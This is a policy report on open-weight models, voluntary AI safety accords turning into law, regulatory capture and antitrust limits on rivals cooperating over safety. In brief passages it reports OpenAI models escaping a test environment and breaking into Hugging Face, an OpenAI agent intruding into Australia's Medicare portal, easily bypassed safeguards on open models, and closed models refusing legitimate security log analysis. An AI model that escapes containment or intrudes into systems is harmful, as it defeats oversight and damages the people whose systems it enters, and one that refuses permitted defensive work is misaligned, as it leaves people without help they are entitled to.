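A large supply of good open models would make AI more like a commodity and could squeeze the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Chip makers gain, because every additional model creates demand for chips. Axios thinks a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights, though Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models and still joined the industry letter supporting open ones. Anthropic hadn't signed it when Axios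 reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them.

### Sincere concern and commercial interest

Max von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the leading companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums, and he thinks they have little to protect them from cheaper competitors. Rules that made open models harder to publish would address both their safety concerns and their commercial problem. He concludes that governments shouldn't let them form a "safety cartel".

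Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, is also suspicious of the timing, because calls to slow down came just as Chinese open models were undercutting American ones on price. She, too, believes the companies are worried about both safety and money.

This is a good argument against letting the companies write the rules, which is how von Thun uses it. He wants public rules such as the EU's AI Act, along with competition rules that keep customers from being locked in. The argument is much less useful for judging whether open models are dangerous, because a warning can be true even when the people giving it have a financial interest in it. Mistral and Nvidia have a financial interest in the opposite view.

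Better evidence comes from testers who don't sell models. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that the open models were also much cheaper to run and their safeguards were easy to bypass, so defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. An organisation that needed six months to fix its systems would generally have finished in time in 2025, but might now be too late.

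UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Part of the test used 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser to see how far the model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any offensive work. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it may have a reason to exaggerate the threat from Chinese models, but the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind hardly does that.

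These results show a real risk, but they don't show that restricting open weights would make everyone safer. In July, OpenAI's closed models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself.

### What would a stricter accord do to open models?

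The accords have had no obvious effect on open-weight development so far, but a stricter text could have one even if it treated every developer alike. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may release a dangerous model if safeguards keep the risk below the company's threshold. A closed and an open-weight developer might have the same model, which would help amateurs make a biological weapon if it didn't refuse. The closed developer could add filters, monitor its customers' requests and release the model. The open-weight developer couldn't rely on safeguards that users can remove, so it would have to get rid of the dangerous ability itself or keep the weights private.

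That difference may be justified, because the danger to the public is different. It would still help incumbents, most of which sell closed models, more directly than the cost of paperwork or testing would.

Governments could instead ask open-weight developers to offer a new model only through their own service at first, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. This would preserve open-weight development, but a model that starts four months behind the leaders and waits another four would be about eight months behind when people could download it.

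## How does a voluntary promise become a rule for everyone?

A company can end up having to follow an accord it never signed. A legislature may copy the promise into law, or a regulator may make compliance easier for companies that sign. A standards body may turn the promise into a technical standard, and large customers may refuse to buy from companies that don't meet it. The first two have clearly happened in AI. Technical standards have gained some legal weight, though not yet through one of these accords. No public buyer, insurer or large customer is known to have required its suppliers to follow an accord on frontier AI.

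### Codification

Codification turns a voluntary commitment into law or regulation. The White House accord, a national text, leaves room for this through what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls a vague reference to future laws. The accord's supporters disagreed about what should follow. Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which does not seem to be a call for legislation.

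California has turned one voluntary promise into law. Sixteen months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish one, whether or not they made that promise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

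Suppose such a developer writes in its framework that specialists will test every new model for help with biological weapons, then releases one without the test. In 2024 it would have risked little more than embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.0025% of revenue, so the court case would probably do more harm than the fine.

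SB 53 added a penalty but left the promise largely unchanged. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul signatories kept a similar freedom. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for federal agencies that can set standards and hold companies to them. It adds that those standards could draw on best practices emerging from industry commitments, so even a critic that wants a much stricter law would base it partly on what companies have promised.

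New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the amended version dropped that prohibition.

The same duties, which companies accepted voluntarily in 2023, may now reach federal law by way of California state law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also mentions the voluntary White House commitments in describing the existing building blocks.

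Other governments are copying from the same list. On 10 November 2026, the day after the Paris Call, Australia announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies that want to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the planned duties, which include publishing a safety framework, allowing independent evaluation and rapidly notifying the government of incidents. Australia is on neither list of Paris signatories. Its immediate reason for acting was the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, which a government review addressed with 18 recommendations. The intrusion probably created the political will to legislate, and ministers could draw the requirements from the earlier voluntary texts.

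Some new proposals are tougher. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. Both resemble measures companies have already offered, namely the shutdown mechanisms of the Paris Call and Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but under a law a company couldn't decide for itself when to use them.

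### Legal advantages for signatories

The EU's AI Act gives little detail on how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary regional code of practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance by other adequate means.

If a developer has signed the code and follows its steps for risk assessment, security and incident reports, the EU's AI Office mainly checks whether it did what the code describes. A developer with a similar model that hasn't signed and has designed its own procedures must explain why they satisfy the Act. The European Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information. It may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The second developer doesn't have to follow the code,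 but its lawyers will surely compare its procedures with it, because the Commission has already accepted the code as adequate.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

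This advantage doesn't obviously favour incumbents. A small developer can sign too, and it probably gains more from a ready-made method than Google, which can afford to design its own. The extra burden falls on companies that can't or won't follow the code. These could include start-ups with unusual ways of building models, but the most prominent example so far is Meta.

Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that model developers had privileged access through separate workshops with the drafters. But if the developers captured the drafting, they did so only in part, because the finished text contains duties they had not accepted elsewhere. Signatories generally have to bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless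 the model is demonstrably as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. These exceptions are much narrower than "where appropriate" in the Paris Call.

### Technical standards

Lawmakers often refer to technical standards instead of writing the details themselves. The AI Act presumes that a company following an official European standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, which is a stronger advantage than signatories of the code get. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, are writing AI standards at the Commission's request. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the committee responsible. The work takes years of meetings, and Microsoft can spare people for it more easily than a charity or a start-up can.

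In the United States, a Texas AI law in force since January 2026 protects a company from liability if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. The law names the latest version of a voluntary framework from NIST. A company can still ignore that framework, but it then loses a useful defence. The law is mostly about harmful uses of AI and has little to do with frontier safety, so this isn't yet a case of an accord becoming a standard.

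California's SB 53 provides a more direct route. According to the digest published by CalMatters, a large developer must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify who decides when the industry has reached a consensus.

### The proposed standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body that could turn voluntary promises into rules for everyone. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, with funding that would "likely mostly come from industry".

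Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently not launched their planned standards body by early December. Most of what is known about the plan comes from anonymous sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but notes that Stan's outlet had not verified the report. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

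The authority would set guidelines for reporting incidents and qualifications for the auditors who assess AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also define how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. This could be its most important task, because many of those commitments depend on words like "appropriate". If the authority decided that a three-day test was appropriate, a start-up and OpenAI could both cite the industry consensus when they offered evaluators three days.

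The three companies' model was FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from inside it, and small, medium-sized and large firms each elect some of the industry members.

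No one has announced comparable arrangements for the AI authority, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers are undefined. Unless a law makes membership compulsory, a company that dislikes a standard can leave. The founders can also write the standards to suit themselves if no public agency has to approve them. According to Asianet Newsable, the White House had told the three to find an industry consensus before the government became involved. If officials later adopt that consensus, the most important decisions will have been made before the government took part.

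### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can impose a rule without a new law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the plausible forecast that start-ups will voluntarily adopt transparency reports and risk assessments once these become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions.

Government purchasing could turn a voluntary promise into a requirement, as it did in cybersecurity. The British government launched a voluntary certificate called Cyber Essentials in 2014 and soon required it of suppliers bidding for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive data. The scheme is no longer really voluntary for firms that want those contracts. The smallest firms pay only a few hundred pounds for the basic certificate.

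In AI, the closest case is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. The company doesn't ask whether a developer has signed an international accord. In the best-known case of pressure from a public buyer, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop limits.

A procurement officer can check a certificate in a minute, but can't easily check whether a supplier has kept an accord's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". If the proposed authority certifies auditors, buyers will have something simple to ask for and could soon start requiring it.

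### What is regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation because they want it, and that they seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, control over substitutes for their products, and help keeping prices up. A leading AI company would benefit from limits on new competitors, and open-weight models are the obvious substitute for its products.

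The theory depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million customers $2 a year and brings four companies $25 million each. The customers lose as much in total as the companies gain, but $2 is too little to make writing to a legislator worth a customer's time. Each company can spend $5 million on lobbying and still gain $20 million, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

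Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the source of the phrase Il Foglio applied to Amodei, also explains why such rules are easy to defend in public. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the Sunday ban, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for it openly. But the two groups cared about different details. The bootleggers benefited from a ban that closed the legal shops, but one the police enforced against everybody would have ruined them.

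That difference suggests a test for AI rules. Safety campaigners and leading developers can both support frameworks and audits, but they disagree about a fixed limit that would keep the developers' own next model off the market. Several leading developers have weakened their promises to stop, and the Paris Call has no shared limit. One would expect this if companies had shaped the texts for their own benefit, but also if they sincerely feared that less careful rivals would overtake them.

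Stigler's theory can explain too much. A critic can say that a company supports a rule because it wants a barrier against competitors, or opposes it because it wants no oversight. One has to look at what a particular rule requires and whom it affects.

### What seventeen experts said

The most direct study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts most often named the following channels.

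| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies | 7 |
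| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The table counts how many of the 17 experts mentioned each channel, not how much influence companies had through it. Seventeen people can't represent the whole field, and the study predates SB 53 and all the 2026 texts. It is good evidence of what informed people worried about, but much weaker evidence that capture has happened.

The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that leading companies want heavy rules to hold back smaller rivals. A company could want weak or heavy regulation, depending on the rule. It would probably prefer a rule it already meets, since that costs it nothing and may prevent a stricter one.

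### Do signatories write rules they already meet?

Brookings says much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Anthropic endorsed the bill and noted that the requirements largely matched its existing practices. AI Central makes the same criticism of the White House accord and its four layers of control.

Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission made the best-known version of this charge at Georgetown University on 15 September 2026, days after Amodei had called for slower development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate the slowdown. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying of the companies, "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes a shorter version, "Regulation plus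 antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

Ferguson's remarks were narrower than some accounts of them suggest. He said he was giving a personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. In these remarks he objected to companies that ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time, and he didn't mention the voluntary accords. Four weeks earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). These views are compatible, since a market can be competitive now and still be vulnerable to new barriers. But he presented no evidence that such barriers exist yet.

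The companies don't all want the same thing, either. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies needed no antitrust exemption to talk about safety.

A law that copies the leading companies' existing practice can still be useful. Brookings thinks it levels the playing field because it applies to leaders that are less careful. It also makes backsliding harder. If a law had fixed the 2023 pledges to pause, Anthropic couldn't have dropped its own in February 2026 by publishing a new policy. SB 53 is only a weak safeguard against backsliding because companies can revise their frameworks, but its heavier duties also don't apply to start-ups with revenue below $500 million. The charge of favouring incumbents fits the White House accord better, since it has no size threshold and a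 legislature that copied it unchanged would impose all four layers on everyone.

### What the companies reply

Companies can answer that they have asked for binding law, which they wouldn't do if they only wanted to avoid oversight. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the accords are a trick to prevent legislation, but it doesn't answer Stigler, who expected industries to seek regulation. So it matters which law they ask for. A federal statute that codified the state laws would require little that OpenAI doesn't already have to do, although it would help people in states that have no such law.

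The companies also reply that they have the expertise, since they run most of the tests and a rule written without them could easily require something useless. Some of those planning the standards authority reportedly believe that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. But OpenAI says in its blueprint that the federal government has resources no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. Because the companies know how their models work and governments know more about some of the dangers, both have a good claim to be consulted, but this expertise doesn't give either of them a right to decide.

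People consulted on a text can end up helping to write it. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III and technology leaders presented principles for responsible AI that followed from a first gathering three months earlier (Associated Press, *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles*, 2026). When the people who will have to follow a text also help present it, it is unlikely to contain much that they strongly oppose.

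### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries have no frontier laboratory and take no part in drafting the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The advisory body concluded that whole parts of the world had been left out. The Paris Call is only slightly more inclusive, since Sierra Leone is the only African country on the Dutch list.

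A country in this position typically receives a finished standard. Suppose health workers in northern Nigeria use a chatbot in Hausa. If the standard requires developers to test safeguards only in English, the developer can truthfully tell the Nigerian government that the model passed, even if it gives dangerous answers in Hausa. Nigerian officials would probably have asked for tests in Hausa if they had helped write the standard. They can write their own rule, but a company may ignore it, or leave the market if the extra testing costs more than the company earns there.

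Australia shows that a country without a leading laboratory can have more influence if its market is rich enough. But its government plans to adjust its rules as global standards evolve, and others will largely write those standards. Stan reports that OpenAI has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI that improves itself. That might produce good standards quickly, but other countries would then depend on rules developed under American leadership at an American company's request.

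A small country that adopts a standard written elsewhere saves the expense of developing one, and a developer that had to satisfy 190 different standards might serve only the largest markets. The objection to adopting outside standards is strongest where conditions differ between countries, as with language, and weakest for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

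### Which rules would limit capture?

Whoever designs the standards authority, or a committee to write the Paris Call's common evaluation framework, could choose voting rules, funding and membership that make capture harder.

Voting rules should prevent incumbents from passing a standard by themselves or blocking one easily. Suppose a board has twelve votes, with three for the founding companies, three for smaller developers and six for people from outside the industry. Under a simple majority, a standard needs seven votes, so the founders need four allies to pass one and three to block it. If the board requires two thirds, or eight votes, they need five allies to pass a standard but only two to block it. A high threshold protects existing practice, even if it looks cautious. Since Wei and colleagues' experts worried mainly about weak rules, a simple majority is probably better.

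Testing is expensive, and Hassabis is probably right that most of the money would have to come from companies. Contributions in proportion to revenue would ease the burden on small developers, but they would also make the body depend most on the largest companies. A company that paid half the budget could get its way by hinting that it might leave. Contributions should therefore be compulsory and fixed for several years, which in practice requires a law.

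Membership should be open to any developer on published terms, with seats reserved for smaller companies, open-weight developers and countries without a frontier laboratory. Many of them would need funding for travel and staff to fill those seats. Members and advisers should also disclose their affiliations. Paul Christiano, reportedly one of the candidates for scientific adviser to the authority, advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

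When governments refer to a private standard in law, they can also name a particular edition as a safeguard. If a law refers to "the latest version", as the Texan defence does for NIST's framework, whoever revises the standard also changes the law. That is tolerable when a public institute makes the revisions, but it would be much riskier with a body founded by three competitors, who could raise or lower the legal requirements for everyone else without a parliamentary vote.

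## When does cooperation between rivals on safety become collusion?

Competitors can generally warn each other about a security flaw, or agree on how to measure a danger, without breaking competition law. They run a much greater risk of breaking it if they agree on which models to release or how fast to develop them, even if they want to prevent a disaster.

The accords encourage rivals to talk about all of these things. Signatories of the Paris Call want companies to share information about serious incidents and to help build a common evaluation framework. In Seoul, companies promised to hold back models above a risk threshold. Since September 2026 the heads of the leading companies have also talked publicly about slowing down.

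Government approval alone doesn't make collusion between rivals legal. In 1940 the US Supreme Court said that oil companies accused of fixing prices would have gained no immunity even if federal officials had tacitly approved their scheme.

### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract does this to some extent, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as unreasonable in themselves ("per se"), and a company can't defend one by showing that it did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking how far the agreement harms competition, whether it also helps competition, and whether the parties could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way.

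Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly distinguishes agreements whose object is to restrict competition from those that only have that effect. It mentions agreements that limit "technical development". But it exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains.

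Both laws require some kind of agreement. A developer that delays its own model without consulting its rivals breaks neither law, and rivals don't break them merely by behaving alike. But a court can infer an agreement from hints and conduct, so companies can be liable without signing anything.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for colluding with rivals, which is $4 billion for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. American customers can also sue for three times their losses under the Sherman Act. Under California's SB 53, the same company risks at most $1 million for each violation of its safety framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore worry more about the company joining an unlawful safety agreement than about it breaking a safety promise.

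American courts are reluctant to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that only Congress can decide otherwise. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert argues that this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, for instance because a common test lets customers compare models.

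### How companies have misused safety standards

By the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), nearly every state had written the society's boiler code into law. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer of such devices was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply implying that they were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority.

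In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied Tube and other steel companies wanted to keep plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, out of an electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting. The members voted 394 to 390 against plastic conduit. Companies may lobby the government together, even for selfish reasons, and Allied Tube claimed the same protection because many governments routinely adopted the code as law. The court rejected this claim because the association was a private body whose members had financial interests in the result.

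In the same judgment, the court accepted that private standards can benefit competition when experts set them on the merits and the rules keep members with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. So a common test for AI models is lawful in principle. But the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could be liable if it let a Google engineer decide whether a start-up's model had passed and he abused that power.

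*Allied Tube* also gives companies a reason to ask for legislation. Three developers that jointly lobby Congress for a legal limit on dangerous models are protected from Sherman Act liability, but they may not be if they agree on the same limit among themselves.

### Four kinds of cooperation

No court seems to have ruled yet on safety cooperation between frontier developers, so the ranking in this table involves some guesswork.

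| What rivals do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Low | The information is technical and needn't reveal anyone's commercial plans |
| Agree on a test | Low to moderate | Each company still decides what to release, but the test could exclude a rival |
| Agree not to release above a risk threshold | High | The agreement limits what customers can buy, though it may be narrow |
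| Agree to slow development | Very high | The companies stop competing to improve their products |

An engineer at Anthropic can probably tell her counterpart at OpenAI that a trick gets past a model's safeguards. If she adds that Anthropic will therefore delay its next model until March, she has revealed commercially useful information, and OpenAI might delay its own. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made a similar distinction for cybersecurity in 2014. According to Mondaq, the agencies reassured companies that shared technical details of threats, but their statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

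Agreeing on a test carries more antitrust risk if companies also agree to boycott anyone who fails it. Agreeing on a release threshold is riskier still, because it limits output directly. The Seoul commitments partly avoid this problem because each company chooses its own threshold. The shared limits that CeSIA wants would protect the public better, but companies would face less antitrust risk if governments imposed them.

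European law may be more tolerant of a narrow threshold. In 1999 the European Commission allowed nearly all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, because buyers would save money on electricity and the environment would benefit. AI developers would find it harder to prove their case, because the value of preventing an attack can't be measured as directly as savings on electricity.

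In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, although they hadn't fixed prices, for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made the air dirtier, whereas an agreed slowdown in AI is meant to make people safer, but both would limit technical development. In the United States, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see an agreed slowdown as a restriction on output or innovation.

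In a 2021 paper in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield analysed how competition law, mainly EU law, conflicts with cooperative AI development. The proposals they discussed included OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level general AI first. They concluded that some proposals could break competition law, but that companies could reduce the risk by designing their cooperation carefully. Most of these proposals were still hypothetical at the time.

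### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says he has long wanted AI companies to compete on safety in a "race to the top", but he now thinks they must also improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was persuaded by AI systems beginning to speed up the building of their successors and by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

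He doesn't propose to halt training. His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company takes in permanent embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic has. The second step is the obvious legal problem, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He wants the US government to mediate or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). But a waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement that resulted from them. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier,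 Part 2* (November 2026). If Congress set the pace, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

Six days after the first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California on behalf of other subscribers. They say the companies made an illegal deal when Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of publication. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they trace the alleged coordination to a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

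Their legal argument, that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", closely resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. It is less clear that there was an agreement. Amodei's essay and the replies might amount to an offer and three acceptances, or to four people expressing similar opinions. If no company delayed a model because of them, the subscribers would also struggle to show they had lost anything.

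### Would a slowdown create a cartel?

The American Conservative argues that the leading companies want to slow down because they are losing money. Each spends heavily on new models so that the others won't overtake it, and an agreement would let them all spend less.

Rival AI companies could gain commercially from slowing down together even if AI weren't dangerous. If two leading companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to keep up with each other, they could agree to cut this to $15 billion. Each would save $5 billion without losing customers to the other, and the customers would get weaker models. So the companies' willingness to slow down together is weak evidence that they are worried about safety. It also doesn't suggest that they are insincere, because a sincere agreement could save them just as much.

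The magazine also compares the plan to American railway cartels, which broke down when members secretly gave customers rebates, so the railways lobbied for compulsory publication of rates to catch cheats. The magazine thinks embedded evaluators would do the same job for AI companies. The comparison is good because rivals who agree to hold back can't trust each other without some form of inspection, but an honest safety agreement needs inspection too. What the evaluators may pass on matters more. A report that a company skipped a promised test helps hold it to its promise, while news of its launch date would help its competitors. An evaluator who works inside several rivals could pass such plans between them even if the companies never met.

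The magazine's other historical parallel is the National Recovery Administration, a 1930s US agency that let industries write their own codes of competition, exempt from antitrust law. Amodei asked for something much narrower, a waiver for safety conversations, whereas many of those codes regulated prices.

A cartel also needs to control most of the supply. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so if the leading American companies stopped improving their models for four months, their customers might be able to download comparable ones. The magazine suspects that Amodei's proposed coordination with China would remove this competition as well. It might, but China's government would have to restrain its own companies to help American ones, which seems a lot to expect.

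In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI should simply slow down. He argues that they don't need permission or an exemption to do so, because they have a duopoly at the frontier and customers want more reliable models anyway. He also advises them "to agree not to build" superintelligence, but that agreement, taken literally, might need an exemption.

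A single company may be able to start a slowdown lawfully. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn's economic model of a race to build human-level AI. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and all firms devote more to speed as more firms join. Firms may keep racing even when they expect a bad result, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. But if one firm credibly commits to going slower, the others should slow down in response, and all can end up better off. Embedded evaluators could make such a commitment believable without any agreement between firms on pace.

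The model assumes that winning the race is extremely valuable, and real companies may overtake a cautious rival. The EU's competition chief, however, has said that competition makes AI less risky, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition probably helps reduce dangers that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, but does much less to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

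### Do companies need an exemption?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They favour structured safety talks until the US government provides better leadership.

Several current and former antitrust officials also think existing law is flexible enough. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

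Companies can reduce the risk of collusion in safety talks by following the advice in Mondaq to define a project narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information, adopt rules on who may participate, and keep their decisions independent. For example, a meeting about a new way around safeguards could have a written agenda and a competition lawyer present. Engineers would attend without sales staff, and smaller developers could join. Each company would then decide for itself whether to delay a release.

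Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a legislative proposal that its authors helped develop, but some of its evidence is good. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that antitrust concerns have kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. New guidance also wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

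These arguments are strongest for joint limits on release, because existing law is unfavourable to them. For instance, several companies might want to give the government 90 days to examine new models instead of 30. Any company that did so alone would lose ground, but an agreement between them might look like a restriction on output. The arguments are weaker for sharing vulnerabilities, because existing law already seems to allow it, though a company might still give something up to be certain.

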